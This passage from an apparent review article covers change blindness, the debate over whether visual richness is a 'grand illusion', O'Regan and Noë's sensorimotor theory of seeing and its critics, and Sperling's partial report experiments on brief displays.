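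In the first experiment, five people spotted 87% of changes when the picture stayed in place and 61% when it jumped. Blackmore and colleagues describe the second figure as close to chance, which seems to understate how well people did. They wrongly reported a change in only 8% of the identical pairs that jumped, so they could often tell changed pairs from identical ones. In a second experiment, 12 people were right 55% of the time when the picture jumped, which was not reliably better than guessing. They were right 65% of the time when it stayed in place but a grey screen interrupted it for a quarter of a second.

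Blackmore and colleagues suggest that the stable visual world may rest on a brief retinal image, a sketchy model of the scene and a mechanism that draws attention to changes. "The richness of our visual world is, to this extent, an illusion," they conclude. Their results are about what people retain from one glance to the next. Nobody measured how much of the first photograph people experienced during the two seconds they looked at it, so the results support at most step 3. They also don't rule out the other explanations of missed changes that Simons and Rensink listed.

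Dennett's version concerns what people assume about their own minds. He imagines someone entering a room papered with identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe. The visitor sees at once that there are hundreds of portraits, but can have looked straight at only one or two. According to Blackmore and colleagues, Dennett thinks the brain represents the rest as something like "more of the same", without representing each one. The visitor is right about what is on the walls but, in Dennett's view, would be wrong to suppose that every portrait is also present in consciousness. Noë and colleagues say he thinks ordinary people tacitly accept step 2, so they assume that any detail they experience must be in their heads. He calls this "a theorist's illusion" but adds that everyone turns out to be a theorist.

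In 1992, O'Regan called people's "subjective impression" of richness an illusion. He traced the impression to how easily people can look things up in the scene. Noë and colleagues take him to mean that people are wrong about their own experience. But his explanation doesn't require the impression to be false, and he later backed away from the word "illusion".

### Seeing detail without a copy of it

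Noë and colleagues reject step 2. They accept that change blindness is evidence against detailed inner models, though not conclusive, but deny it shows that seeing detail requires such models. The experiments raised the question of whether seeing consists of building a detailed model. Someone who defines seeing that way, and so concludes that people without the model do not see the detail, assumes an answer to that question.

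A defender of step 2 might reply that experience must have some basis in the brain, so detailed experience must have a detailed basis. Noë and colleagues answer that seeing takes time. A person learns the details of a street by looking at one part and then another. Poor vision away from the centre of gaze limits only what they can learn from a single fixation.

This blocks the argument, because its defenders have not established step 2, but it does not show that step 2 is false or how much a person experiences during a single fixation. If the thesis is about one moment, what people could find out over the next ten seconds doesn't answer it unless experience itself is spread over time, as Noë and colleagues propose.

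They also dispute the usual reading of step 1. Blackmore and colleagues had written that people believe they see a complete and uniformly detailed picture. Noë and colleagues ask the reader to look out of a window and hold their gaze still. Things near the edge of view are harder to make out, and they seem that way to the viewer. The viewer does not see every detail equally clearly, but correctly sees *that* the world is detailed everywhere. The detail seems to be outside the window, where it is, and not in the viewer's brain.

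Even careful observers find it difficult to describe the edge of their visual field. Noë and colleagues mention the physicist Ernst Mach, who tried to draw his own visual field and let the drawing fade to white at the edges. White paper shows indistinctness poorly, since the edge of the visual field does not look white. But someone who rejects Mach's drawing can still think the edge looks less sharp than the centre.

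If Noë and colleagues are right about step 1, people have no false belief about uniform detail for an experiment to correct. Their surprise at change blindness would then need another explanation. Noë and colleagues compare it to the surprise of watching a skilled magician. People think they should notice what happens in front of them and find that they haven't.

### An error about time

Clark (2002), in *Is Seeing All It Seems?*, describes an online card trick. The website shows six similar cards, such as court cards, and asks the visitor to memorize one. After a brief distraction, five cards appear, and the chosen card is missing. The trick fooled Clark several times. None of the five cards was among the original six, but a visitor who remembers only "lots of court cards" and the chosen card will assume the others are unchanged.

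Clark's position lies between the thesis and its rejection. He accepts that the brain keeps only a sparse record of the scene from moment to moment, but he thinks this leaves little room for people to be wrong about their experience. If a scene seems coloured right to its edges, people are right that it seems that way, and they are also right about the scene, which really is coloured to its edges. Any error must lie in the beliefs they form because of their experience, such as the belief that the brain is building a complete and constantly updated picture.

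People have rich detail available as they look around, but some may conclude that they have all of it at a single instant, which is the mistake Clark takes most seriously. He compares vision to a web page full of links, which seems rich because a visitor can reach so much else with a click. Similarly, someone who knows a lot about pulp detective novels does not have all of that knowledge in mind at once, but knows that they can retrieve what they need. Clark calls the experience of visual richness an experience of "problem-solving poise".

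On this account, people are right that the detail is available. But if many of them also mistakenly believe that they are experiencing all of it at this instant, a smaller version of the grand illusion thesis is true. How far Clark's view differs from the thesis therefore depends partly on how many people make this mistake, which he does not try to measure.

Another possibility, which Jeremy Wolfe proposed in 1999, is that people experience all the detail but immediately forget nearly all of it. Experience would then be as rich as it seems, even though little of it is remembered. Clark finds this unconvincing, partly because of an experiment on inattentional blindness in which people watched a video and counted one team's basketball passes. In one condition, a solid-looking gorilla walked among the players, and 35% of viewers failed to spot it. The gorilla was in view for up to nine seconds,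 and Clark, following Simons, doubts that anyone could consciously see it for that long and then forget it. This is a good reply for the gorilla, but it is weaker for many of the changes that people miss, because a person could much more easily see a detail such as the exact height of a railing and forget it a moment later.

### What ordinary people get wrong

Cohen asks which false belief the experiments could have exposed. He requires that the belief be false, that ordinary people hold it, and that change blindness and inattentional blindness clearly show it to be false.

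The belief that the brain contains a detailed picture of the scene meets these conditions poorly. Cohen says that ordinary people have beliefs about trees and train schedules, but not about visual representations, which concern cognitive scientists. Noë and colleagues had made a similar point. Cohen goes further and, like Simons and Rensink, denies that missing changes shows that people lack detailed representations.

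Cohen compares vision with grammar. One theory held that a passive sentence contains a silent trace in the place a noun phrase has moved from. Speakers can't report any such trace, but linguists did not count this against the theory, because they had no reason to expect speakers to have access to every feature of their mental representations. Cohen thinks vision scientists can likewise claim that the brain represents things people can't report, provided that they have independent evidence for it. He finds some in studies where people look longer at a changed object even though they do not report the change.

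The more radical belief, that the brain has visual representations at all, is even harder to dismiss as an illusion. Anyone who does so must explain without representations how people remember the colour of the coffee cup they used yesterday. Cohen recommends keeping visual representations but giving up the idea that they are like photographs.

That leaves people's more ordinary belief that they will notice large objects and events in plain view. This belief does meet his conditions. People have good reason to hold it, because they usually do notice such things. When they don't, they are unaware of it, so their own experience never counts against the belief. Courts rely on it too. Juries give eyewitness testimony great weight, and the United States Federal Rules of Evidence make an exception to the ban on hearsay for a statement that someone made while perceiving an event or immediately afterwards.

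Cohen compares the mistake to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. People are generally good at comparing lengths, and the illusion reveals a condition in which they are not, just as change blindness reveals conditions in which they are bad at noticing things. He grants that change blindness is much more surprising, but thinks this is because people hold the belief more deeply, not because it is a different kind of belief. *Exploiting failures in metacognition through magic* attributes the surprise to a combination of overrated perceptual skills and false beliefs about mental representations, so Cohen and Dennett may each have part of the explanation.

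Cohen's list of candidates omits a belief that many people might hold. Someone who has never thought about the brain can still look at a tree and think, "I can see every leaf." This belief is about their own experience and needs no theory of representations, so Cohen's argument about what ordinary people believe does not rule it out. His requirement that the experiments show the belief to be false is a better defence, because a person who fails to notice a change to a leaf may still have been seeing the leaf beforehand.

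### Change blindness blindness

Psychologists have tested the belief that Cohen describes, and they call the overconfidence they found "change blindness blindness". In 2000 Daniel Levin and three colleagues asked people whether they would notice changes that had been hard to detect in earlier experiments. Beck, Levin and Angelone (2007) report in *Change blindness blindness* that people predicted success 83% of the time for changes that only 11% of the original participants had noticed. Predictions remained too high even when people imagined a gap of more than an hour between the two views. In a later study, fewer than 15% of people mentioned memory when explaining their predictions, and some said that changes would "just pop out".

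Beck and colleagues then compared predictions with performance on the same pictures. Each picture showed a room or table with 4 to 11 objects. After a blank lasting a fifth of a second, one object had been replaced by another, such as a clock by a wall hanging. Twenty-three people looked for such changes in 16 pictures. Another 102 people were shown only one change, which they did not expect because they were searching the picture for a pair of glasses that wasn't there. Two more groups of 25 were told what would change, saw the change marked with arrows, and said whether they would have noticed it.

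| | Predicted success (%) | Actual success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Changes from earlier experiments (2000) | 83 | 11 |
| Unexpected change (2007) | 83 | 38 |
| Change that people were looking for (2007) | 71 | 78 |

The 83% for unexpected changes in 2007 is the share of people who predicted they would notice most of the changes used in the comparison. On average, people in that group predicted success for 68% of all the changes they judged, still far above the actual rate of 38%. Crowded pictures made unexpected changes much harder to notice. People noticed them 65% of the time among four objects, but only 9% of the time among ten.

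People's predictions were too high for unexpected changes, but not when they imagined looking for a change. Both groups saw the same arrows, which helps to rule out the explanation that any change seems obvious once someone has pointed it out. People seem not to realise how much it helps to be looking for a change. In a second experiment, telling people about the search for glasses did not lower their predictions. When people judged both kinds of task, they expected to do about 11 percentage points better if they were looking for changes. The actual difference was about 40 points (78% versus 38%).

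Smilek, Eastwood and colleagues (2007) responded to this work in *Metacognitive errors in change detection*, stressing the difference between the laboratory and ordinary life. Everyday changes usually come with a transient, so people who expect to notice them will often be right. People who make confident predictions may therefore be applying a sensible judgement about ordinary circumstances to an unusual one.

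People's estimates also shift as they gain experience of the task. Loussouarn, Gabriel and Proust (2011), in *Exploring the informational sources of metaperception*, showed 40 students in Japan flickering pictures in which the change began only after several seconds. When students found the change, they marked on a time bar when they thought it had begun. A mark placed too late meant that they had underestimated how long they had missed it. The researchers varied when the change began and gave some students false feedback that understated or overstated how long they had missed it.

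Both the length of the search and the feedback influenced the students' estimates. Loussouarn and colleagues argue that a fixed belief in camera-like vision can't explain why one person's estimates vary from trial to trial. Cohen describes a flicker study by Brian Scholl in which people made a related error. When they finally found a change, they insisted that it must have started only just before they saw it.

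### Is a wrong prediction a wrong belief about experience?

Suppose a woman looks at a room and predicts that she would notice if someone replaced the clock. Her prediction depends on how well she thinks she can see the clock, and on whether she expects to remember it and compare it with what she sees next. If the prediction is wrong, any of these assumptions may be at fault, so she may still have been right about how well she could see the clock.

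The studies suggest that people's overconfidence about noticing changes often does not come from their beliefs about what they see. People were still overconfident with a gap of more than an hour, when success would depend on memory and not on what they were experiencing at the time. If their overconfidence came from a belief that they see everything in detail, it should also have appeared when they imagined looking for changes, and in the 2007 experiment it did not. Change blindness blindness is therefore good evidence that people overrate their ability to notice things, but not that they experience less than they think.

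The comment that changes would "just pop out" might express a belief that one is aware of everything in view, or only an accurate memory of how changes normally draw attention. Asking people whether they would notice a change doesn't distinguish between the two.

Frankish (2025), in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, revives the stronger reading. For him the illusion consists in "false beliefs and expectations about our own experience", so expecting to notice a change can count as part of it. He asks the reader to imagine a picture in which a car turns from red to green during a flicker. If the viewer's inner experience of the colour changes too, the viewer is wrong about that experience, because they haven't noticed the change. If the viewer still experiences red until they notice the change, the experience can't be what makes them notice it.

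Frankish aims this argument at the view that people know their own experience with certainty, and it does raise a problem for that view. But it doesn't show that experience is sparse. The viewer could experience a red car and then a green one, each in full detail, and be right about both at the time. Their only error would be about how the two experiences are related, because they failed to compare them.

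### Can introspection settle the matter?

Clark thinks there is little room for error about how things visually seem. Schwitzgebel (2007) disagrees in *No unchallengeable epistemic authority, of any sort, regarding our own conscious experience*. He thinks there are facts about a person's experience and that the person can get them badly wrong. On his view, someone who says that their visual experience is full of stable, photographic detail is mistaken. He compares such people to eyewitnesses in court, whose reports deserve a serious hearing but may be false.

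Schwitzgebel criticises Dennett for giving people too much authority about their own experience. Dennett accepts that people can be wrong about it, but he also compares them to novelists, whose word about their own fiction is final. Conan Doyle can't be wrong about the colour of Sherlock Holmes's easy chair, because there is no real chair for him to be wrong about. Schwitzgebel objects that if reports of experience were like that, there would be no facts for people to get wrong, and Dennett could not say that they overestimate how much they experience.

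Schwitzgebel also argues that reports of experience can be corrected even though nobody else can check them directly. He imagines that you are the only person to have visited a remote island, and you come back with a description of a flower. Botanists who know closely related flowers from nearby islands might still have good reason to think you got one feature wrong. In the same way, he argues, scientists could know enough about vision to correct what people say about their experience.

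Scientists have measured how sharply people see, what they remember and what they can report, but they have no separate record of visual experience to compare with the reports. When someone fails to report a detail, scientists can't conclude that the person did not experience it unless they assume that people experience only what they can report. Philosophers who believe that people experience more than they can access, a claim known as overflow, reject this assumption.

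Doubts about introspection affect both sides of this debate, because both rely on it. Defenders of the grand illusion thesis use people's reports to establish that experience seems uniformly rich, then argue that those people are wrong about it. Noë and colleagues, who criticize the thesis, are also reporting how experience seems when they say that the view from a window does not seem equally clear everywhere. If careful observers disagree about this, some may be misdescribing their experience, their experiences may differ, or they may be using words such as "detailed" in different ways, so neither side can simply treat its own description as the data.

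The most promising evidence for the thesis comes from tests of what people can see now, because these do not depend on memory of an earlier picture. Clark describes one of Dennett's demonstrations, which is like the coloured pencil test but uses a playing card. People are surprised by how close to the centre of their vision the card must come before they can tell its colour. If they expected to see its colour much further out, they were wrong about their present vision, not just their memory.

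Even so, their mistake was about whether they could identify the colour of a small card. Frankish concludes from a similar test that only the small central part of visual experience is rich and colourful. Haun's model, in which colour persisted towards the edge of view, gives some reason to doubt this. A person who can't tell whether a card at the edge of view is red or black may still be right that the lawn behind it looks green.

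## Seeing as access: the sensorimotor account and its critics

Whether someone sees the lawn at the edge of their view depends partly on what seeing is. O'Regan and Noë argued in 2001 that seeing is an activity in which people explore the world, with practical knowledge of how their sensory input will change as they move. They called the regular patterns in these changes sensorimotor contingencies. O'Regan's earlier idea of an outside memory explained where the detail of a scene is kept, and the new theory also tried to explain what it is to experience that detail.

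### The laws of looking

Suppose you look at the middle of a long horizontal line and then at a point above it. The line's image moves to a different part of the curved retina, and on a flattened map of the retina it would change from straight to curved. The active region of the visual cortex changes even more. It is thick in the middle and tapers towards the ends when you look straight at the line, but shrinks to a thin banana shape that carries little information about colour when you look above it. If seeing depended on an inner picture, the brain would have to correct these distortions to keep the line looking straight.

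If your eye moves along the line instead, every receptor that was on the line's image is still on it, so the pattern of activity stays the same. We can show this by treating the line as endless and its image as flat. Each point on the line has the form **a** + *t***d**, where **a** is a fixed point, **d** is the line's direction and *t* is any number. Moving the eye a distance *s* along the line turns each point into **a** + (*t* − *s*)**d**. Since *t* can be any number, *t* − *s* can be too, so the set of points is unchanged.

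This would be true however the eye was wired to the brain. If someone scrambled the optic nerve, the activity in the cortex would look nothing like a line, but it would still stay the same as the eye moved along one. A brain could therefore identify a straight line by how its input changes or stays the same as the eye moves, without forming a straight pattern anywhere. The example does not show that human brains work this way.

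Some of these laws come from the eye. The whole image shifts when the eye turns, disappears during a blink and expands when a person walks forward. Sounds don't behave like this, although turning the head changes how much sooner a sound reaches one ear than the other. O'Regan and Noë think that such laws, and not the nerves that carry the signals, make seeing different from hearing.

Other sensorimotor laws depend on the object. A round coin projects an ellipse when it tilts, which surprised one patient who was born blind and later gained sight. A boy described by the surgeon William Cheselden in 1728 could not understand how his father's large face could fit into a locket.

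The most striking evidence for the theory comes from a device that turned a camera's image into vibrations on a blind person's back. Users generally could not identify objects while the camera was fixed, but they could once they controlled it. With practice, they located objects in front of them rather than on their skin. They could also move the vibrators from the back to the forehead without relearning how to use the device. O'Regan and Noë conclude that these people really saw, though poorly and without colour. Paul Bach-y-Rita, who studied the device, preferred to put "see" in quotation marks.

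In O'Regan and Noë's theory, visual awareness requires cognitive access as well as knowledge of the laws of vision. In one of their examples, a driver deep in conversation steers correctly behind a red car without noticing its colour. The driver's brain uses these laws to control the steering, much as an automatic pilot would. The driver becomes aware of the red only when information about the colour also contributes to thought, planning or speech.

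### Presence as access

O'Regan had earlier proposed that people can consult the scene whenever they need to. The 2001 theory adds that the feeling that the whole scene is present consists in knowing how to reach the rest of it. Noë developed this idea in his book *Action in Perception* (2004). When a person looks at a tomato, they see only the front, but it looks like a solid object with a back. In Noë's view, the back is present because it is accessible, since the person knows that moving to one side would bring it into view. He explains the unattended detail of a scene in the same way, which is partly why he denies that its richness is an illusion.

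In 2005, O'Regan and colleagues tried to specify which kinds of access make something seem present to the senses. They started with alerting capacity, the power to seize attention, and added "corporality", the extent to which sensory input changes when the body moves. An object in full view has a lot of both.

O'Regan and colleagues also apply the two properties to senses other than vision. Signals from the muscles and joints change whenever a person moves, but they do not attract attention. The researchers say this is why people know where their limbs are without much sensation of it. Anyone who thinks that holding an arm in the air feels a certain way will be less convinced. O'Regan and colleagues describe both properties as measurable, but they placed thoughts, pains and sights on their chart by argument rather than measurement.

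### Can an ability be an experience?

An experience happens at a particular time, while an ability can last for years without being used. A sleeping person has the ability to see the bedroom but is not seeing it.

O'Regan and Noë deal with this partly by requiring that people be using their knowledge at the time. The brain retains what it has learned about many kinds of object, but a person uses only the knowledge that applies to the object in view. They also distinguish between being visually conscious in general, which means being ready to become aware of things, and being conscious of a particular feature, such as the shape of a car.

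In a commentary printed with the article, the philosopher Justin Broackes objects that this still leaves out too much. While he looks at some books on his desk, he is indistinctly aware of a sheet of paper to the left. He could close his eyes a moment later and say what colour the paper was. So he seems to have been seeing the paper while attending to the books, not merely to have been able to see it. Defenders of the theory can reply that awareness comes in degrees and that he was attending to the paper a little. But then he was already taking in some information about the paper, and his awareness of it did not consist only in the ability to look.

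The back of the tomato raises the question more sharply, because no light from it reaches the eye. O'Regan and Noë discuss a similar case, in which someone holding a bottle feels that the whole bottle is there while touching only parts of it. They say this feeling is based on what the person knows *now* about what they can do.

This seems a better answer than saying that the ability itself makes up the experience. Knowing or expecting something can be a present state that begins when the bottle touches the hand, and the ability to explore the bottle is what the knowledge is about. But if a present state of knowledge accounts for the experience, defenders of this answer need to say whether that state is a state of the brain and whether it represents the bottle.

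Noë goes further and argues that access explains how people experience even the parts of a scene they look at directly, because they never take in every detail of those parts either. But if every detail were present only because a person could look at it, nothing would explain why the front of a tomato seems much more vividly present than the back. The theory can explain the difference by appealing to the actual input from the front and to how easily a change there would attract attention, but it then relies on more than access.

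### Three claims about inner representation

Opponents of inner pictures have defended at least three claims, each stronger than the last:

1. The brain has no detailed inner model of the scene.
2. Visual experience does not consist in activating inner representations, whether they are detailed or sparse.
3. Basic perception has no representational content at all.

People do not fuse images across saccades, which supports the claim that they have no detailed internal model of the scene, at least if that model is a picture made from successive glimpses. Change blindness is weaker evidence for the claim, since people can miss a change to something they remember. Copying tasks show that people can often manage without such a model, but they may still have one.

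None of these results supports the claim that experience consists in something other than activating representations. A brain that represented only three objects could still produce experience by activating those representations.

O'Regan and Noë have a separate argument for that claim. They imagine that scientists find a tiny projection room in a monkey's pineal gland, with a screen that perfectly matches whatever the monkey is aware of seeing. The discovery would not explain why images on the screen make the monkey see. They conclude that seeing must be something the whole animal does in its surroundings, with the brain's help. They compare it to dancing with a partner, which requires the partner as well as brain activity.

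The example gives good reason to doubt that a match between brain activity and experience explains experience, but it does not show that experience is an activity of the whole animal. In another commentary, the psychologist Klaus Oberauer asks why using sensorimotor contingencies should feel like anything, if activating a representation does not explain the feeling. O'Regan and Noë answer that no extra feeling needs to be produced. They compare seeing red to driving a Porsche, which in their view feels the way it does because of how the car accelerates, turns and changes gear, not because of a separate sensation.

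The strongest claim comes from the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). Myin also co-wrote the 2005 paper. Hutto and Myin accept that brain states vary with the world, but deny that this is enough for representational content. The rings in a tree trunk vary with the tree's age, but they have no content, because content must be able to be correct or incorrect. Hutto and Myin argue that nobody has explained how basic perception could acquire content from natural processes alone. In their view, content arises with language and shared practices.

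Hutto and Myin challenge other philosophers to explain what makes a brain state *about* something. Many reply that biological function supplies a standard of correctness. For example, a frog's brain state might misrepresent a pellet as a fly because the state's function is to guide the frog to food. Hutto and Myin agree that evolution can direct an animal towards flies, but deny that this gives its brain states conditions of truth or accuracy. Experiments on how much people remember can't settle this dispute, because either side could hold that the brain retains a great deal of detail or very little.

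### Does knowing how to look require a representation?

Some of O'Regan and Noë's descriptions sound representational. They write that the brain extracts laws from its input and that these laws code an object's shape. But they stress that knowledge of these laws is practical. People can't state the laws that a curved surface obeys, but they notice when the laws are broken, for example when new glasses make things seem to distort as the head moves.

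Practical knowledge can still depend on representations. The neuroscientists Vittorio Gallese and Christian Keysers argue this in their commentary, citing an experiment in which blind people explored their surroundings with a light sensor. The participants could feel that an object was in front of them even when the sensor gave no signal, so they must have been relying on what they had learned about its location. Gallese and Keysers call this a representation, though not a picture, and suggest that it might be a forward model, which the brain uses to predict the results of its own movements.

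O'Regan and Noë's example of a guided missile also involves something close to a representation. They say that a missile that temporarily loses sight of an aeroplane is still tracking it if it "knows" how to turn to bring the plane back into view. To do this, the missile must carry information about where the plane is likely to be and use it in place of a signal from the plane. A simpler adjustment, such as turning left whenever the image drifts left, might not need a representation.

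Seeing the back of a tomato involves knowledge of something that is not currently affecting the eye, so that knowledge resembles the missile's tracking more than this simple adjustment. It therefore probably requires some representation in the ordinary sense, though far less than a detailed model. Hutto and Myin see the same risk in the theory and recommend that its defenders stop using knowledge to explain basic perception.

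### Dreams and hallucinations

Dreams are a problem for both the sensorimotor account and the idea of an outside memory. In their commentary, the philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie take dreams as compelling evidence that brain activity is sometimes enough for visual experience. In another commentary, the neuroscientist Ernst Niebur adds that electrical stimulation of the cortex can produce vivid perceptions that patients cannot control.

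O'Regan and Noë's reply about the instability of dreams concerns whether dreams contain detailed pictures. It does not answer O'Brien and Opie, because an unstable experience is still an experience. O'Regan and colleagues address the objection more directly. They say that people can have a sensation while doing nothing and receiving no sensory input, as long as they are in the mental state that normally goes with knowing that the relevant sensorimotor contingencies apply. Dreamers wrongly take these contingencies to apply, and can sometimes discover the mistake by trying to switch on a light.

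This explains how dreams are possible, but it is hard to reconcile with the comparison to dancing. If the right mental state is enough for a dreamed kitchen, and the brain can be in that state during sleep, then the experience does not need the world in the way that dancing needs a partner. A defender could still say that waking experience, unlike dreaming, includes the world, but would need some reason to think the two differ in what makes them up, even when they seem alike to the person having them.

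### Pictures that vanish before the eyes can move

People can recognise a photograph that disappears before they have time to move their eyes. O'Regan and Noë point out that such pictures are familiar, call seeing without movement an exception, and collect evidence that it is difficult. In one study, people could not count more than four dots when the image was fixed on the retina. Images held perfectly still on the retina also fade or break up.

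The fading is weaker evidence than it looks. O'Regan and Noë acknowledge that some of it probably happens because cells early in the visual system respond poorly to unchanging light, which would be true even if seeing had nothing to do with exploration. Keeping the eyes still also does not always make vision worse. In a commentary, the neuroscientist Burkhart Fischer describes a pattern in which short strokes make long parallel lines look tilted. He reports that people see the lines as parallel after looking steadily at a point in the middle for several seconds.

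The better reply is that movement is necessary for learning to see, but not for every act of seeing. This fits the experiments with flashed pictures, although it means that the results of past exploration are now in the brain. A flash of an unfamiliar pattern is harder to explain, because people may still experience a pattern they can't identify. The theory could appeal to more general knowledge of how edges and colours behave.

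### Experience under paralysis

In his commentary, the philosopher Ned Block uses paralysis to argue against the theory. He imagines someone whose damaged eyes can distinguish only a few shades of light and dark, roughly what a person would see with half a ping-pong ball over each eye. This person is also paralysed and can do little more than blink. So few regularities connect their movements with their sensory input that a programmer could code them all into an ordinary laptop. If sharing the regularities meant sharing the experience, the laptop would experience what the person does. Block thinks it obviously experiences nothing. He adds that people who have been completely paralysed for a time often report normal experience during it.

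Block treats the theory as a kind of behaviourism, which identifies mental states with patterns of input and output. O'Regan and Noë have grounds to reject this description, since in their article the perceiver must know the sensorimotor contingencies and use that knowledge in thought and planning. A paralysed person meets this requirement because they still have and use the knowledge they acquired when they could move, whereas a laptop does not meet it.

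The reply rescues the theory from Block's example by making what happens inside the perceiver essential. Block argues for something similar when he describes two computers that give the same answers to sums at the same speed, although one works in decimal and the other converts everything to binary. He thinks experience depends on the inner processes, which can differ even when input and output are the same.

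In her commentary, Susan Blackmore proposes a test of the stronger version of the theory. One person would explore a scene by moving their eyes, while a second person received the same changing images but could not affect them. Blackmore says the theory predicts that the second person would be blind. If seeing requires only knowing what movements would do, a more natural prediction is that the second person would see a scene that slides about in confusing ways.

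Niebur describes a similar case in touch. If a lump of clay moved unpredictably in someone's hands, they would surely feel it, even though they could not master its movements. Defenders of the theory can reply that the person would still know a few things, such as that the feeling would stop if they let go. But this is very little knowledge to explain such a vivid experience.

### Clark's charge of sensorimotor chauvinism

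In their commentary, Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio accept much of the theory but ask about a being whose eyes make saccades slightly faster than ours. Its sensory input would change in slightly different ways as it looked around. If those changes make up visual experience, its experience should differ too. They see no reason to assume this, and call the assumption "sensorimotor chauvinism".

In *Is Seeing All It Seems?*, Clark proposes a looser connection between seeing and movement. He draws on the theory that the brain has one visual system for guiding movements and another for recognising things and thinking about them. In his view, conscious vision is most closely connected with reasoning and deliberate action, and fine details of eye movement affect it only indirectly.

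A brain-damaged patient known as DF provides some support. According to Melvyn Goodale's commentary, she can't tell horizontal lines from vertical ones or say whether two simple shapes are the same. But when she reaches for an object, her hand takes up the right angle and grip before she touches it. O'Regan and Noë say she is partly aware of the object's form. Goodale thinks she has no visual experience of form, although he allows that the theory can accommodate this. Her mastery guides her hand but is not available for thought, and the theory requires both for awareness.

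Clark and Toribio themselves suggest that the same requirement could answer their objection. A tiny difference in saccade speed might not affect anything a person can think about, in which case it need not affect their awareness. But this reply moves the theory closer to Clark's.

In the mid-twentieth century, Ivo Kohler had people wear goggles that tinted one side of their view blue and the other yellow. After some days they reported that colours looked normal again. O'Regan and colleagues take this as support for their theory, because people had learned the new sensorimotor contingencies. But if a wall can look the same white under both the old and new contingencies, the experience does not depend on the exact contingencies. A defender could question whether the colours looked exactly as they had before. O'Regan and Noë mention a researcher who wore inverting goggles and found that he could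 still tell his adapted vision from his earlier vision. Kohler described his participants' reports only informally, so we can't tell from them how close the match was.

### Causes and constituents

Block, in a 2005 review of Noë's book, and the philosopher Jesse Prinz, a year later, accept that movement affects experience but object that Noë treats a cause of experience as part of what experience is. Flour and an oven are both needed to make a loaf of bread, but only the flour is part of the loaf.

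In the camera experiments, controlling the camera helped blind people learn to perceive objects in front of them, so it was a cause of what they later perceived. This does not show that controlling the camera was part of each experience. In one incident, the camera's zoom changed suddenly and made an object seem to rush towards a trained user. The user leaned back and raised their arms protectively, even though the vibrations were on their back and they had done nothing to make the image grow.

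O'Regan and colleagues defend their approach by comparing experience with life. People once thought that an unknown vital essence caused breathing, metabolism and cell division. Biologists now think that being alive consists in such processes and that there is no further essence. O'Regan and colleagues suggest that the features of a sensation may likewise be features of a skill, and that nothing else has to generate the sensation.

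The comparison shows that identifying experience with a skill is not necessarily confused, but it does not show that the identification is right or that the skill extends beyond the brain. Dreams and electrical stimulation support Block and Prinz on the last point, because in both cases people seem to have experiences while the usual loop between movement and sensory input is broken. The camera experiments fit either view.

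### Seth's predictive version

The neuroscientist Anil Seth offered a way to keep much of the theory while accepting that the relevant knowledge is in the brain. In *A predictive processing theory of sensorimotor contingencies* (2014), he starts from the idea that the brain models the possible causes of its sensory input. The brain uses this model to predict the input, then uses any errors to correct the model or to prompt a movement that improves the match between prediction and input.

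Seth adds that the model also predicts how the input would change if the person made movements they may never make. When someone looks at a tomato, for example, their brain predicts what they would see if they leaned to the left or picked it up. He proposes that the tomato seems really present because the brain has a rich set of these conditional predictions about it.

Seth applies the proposal to synaesthesia, in which one kind of experience regularly brings on another. Some people experience red whenever they see a black letter A, but they do not usually think the ink itself is red. Seth suggests that the brain makes few predictions about how this red would change as the person moved, and that the red therefore seems less real than the colour of a tomato.

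This version can answer several of the objections more easily. The model can still operate during dreams and paralysis, and someone who has built it up over years can apply it to a picture shown for a moment. But Seth's explanation relies on inner representations, so it conflicts with both the claim that experience has nothing to do with activating them and Hutto and Myin's claim that basic perception has no content.

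It is still compatible with the brain having no detailed inner model of the scene. The brain could predict that a tomato has a round red back without storing every mark on it. Predicting exactly what every possible movement would reveal would require even more detail than an inner picture contains, so the predictions must mostly be general.

Smell is a difficult case for any account that explains presence by the effects of movement. O'Regan and colleagues admit that these effects are less clear for smell than for vision, though sniffing and moving the head do make a difference. Yet a strong smell of gas can seem fully present to someone who doesn't know which way to turn to make it weaker.

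## How much is experienced in a single glance

Both sides of the grand illusion dispute accept that people can take in a lot of detail by looking around for several seconds. They disagree about how much people experience in a single moment. A person might experience nearly everything in view but lose most of it before they can report it, or might experience only a few things in detail. Psychologists have tried to find out which is true by showing people displays too briefly for their eyes to move, and by varying what they ask about and when.

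### Reporting one row

People who see a dozen letters for a fraction of a second can usually name about four. In studies going back to 1883, participants insisted that they had seen more than they could remember. Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, realised that asking people to name every letter could not test this, because they might forget some letters while reporting others. He instead used the principle behind school examinations, that an examiner can estimate how much a student knows by asking about a small part of the course, as long as the student doesn't know in advance which part.

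Five trained observers saw cards for 50 milliseconds. The fullest cards had 12 letters and digits in three rows of four. When observers tried to write down the whole card, they got an average of 4.3 symbols right. In other trials, a high, middle or low tone told them to write down only the top, middle or bottom row. When the tone came just as the card disappeared, they got an average of 3.03 of the four symbols right. They could not have known in advance which row they would need, so they would presumably have done about as well on either of the others. Multiplying 3.03 by the three rows gives 9.1 symbols that they could have drawn on.

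| When the tone sounded | Correct in the chosen row (%) | Estimated symbols available (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the card appeared | 82 | 9.8 |
| As the card disappeared | 76 | 9.1 |
| One second later | 38 | 4.6 |

With a one-second delay, the estimate was almost as low as when observers tried to report everything, because the extra symbols had already faded from iconic memory. Sperling regarded 9.1 symbols as a minimum, since a better procedure might have revealed more.

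The calculation estimates how much information people could use to answer, not what they experienced. Ward (2018), in *Downgraded phenomenology*, points out that Sperling did not directly study how the cards looked to his observers, who also had 12 sessions of practice. Sperling told them to think of the task as reading letters lit by a fading flash, not as a memory test. Although this may describe their experience, it was an instruction rather than a finding.

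### Cues that come a second late

Landman, Spekreijse and Lamme (2003), in *Large capacity storage of integrated objects before change blindness*, combined Sperling's method with change detection. People saw an array of rectangles, then a blank screen, then the array again, sometimes with one rectangle rotated. They detected changes much better when a cue pointed to the relevant rectangle during the blank than when the cue came after the second array had appeared. The first array was already gone in both cases, so people must have retained more of it than change detection normally reveals.

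Landman and colleagues used so few rectangles that people might have memorised them in groups. Sligte, Scholte and Lamme (2008), in *Are There Multiple Visual Short-Term Memory Stores?*, therefore showed up to 32 rectangles for a quarter of a second. The cue came either almost immediately or one second after the rectangles vanished, or just after the second array appeared. The experimenters also rotated every rectangle except the cued one, so that remembering the overall pattern would not help.

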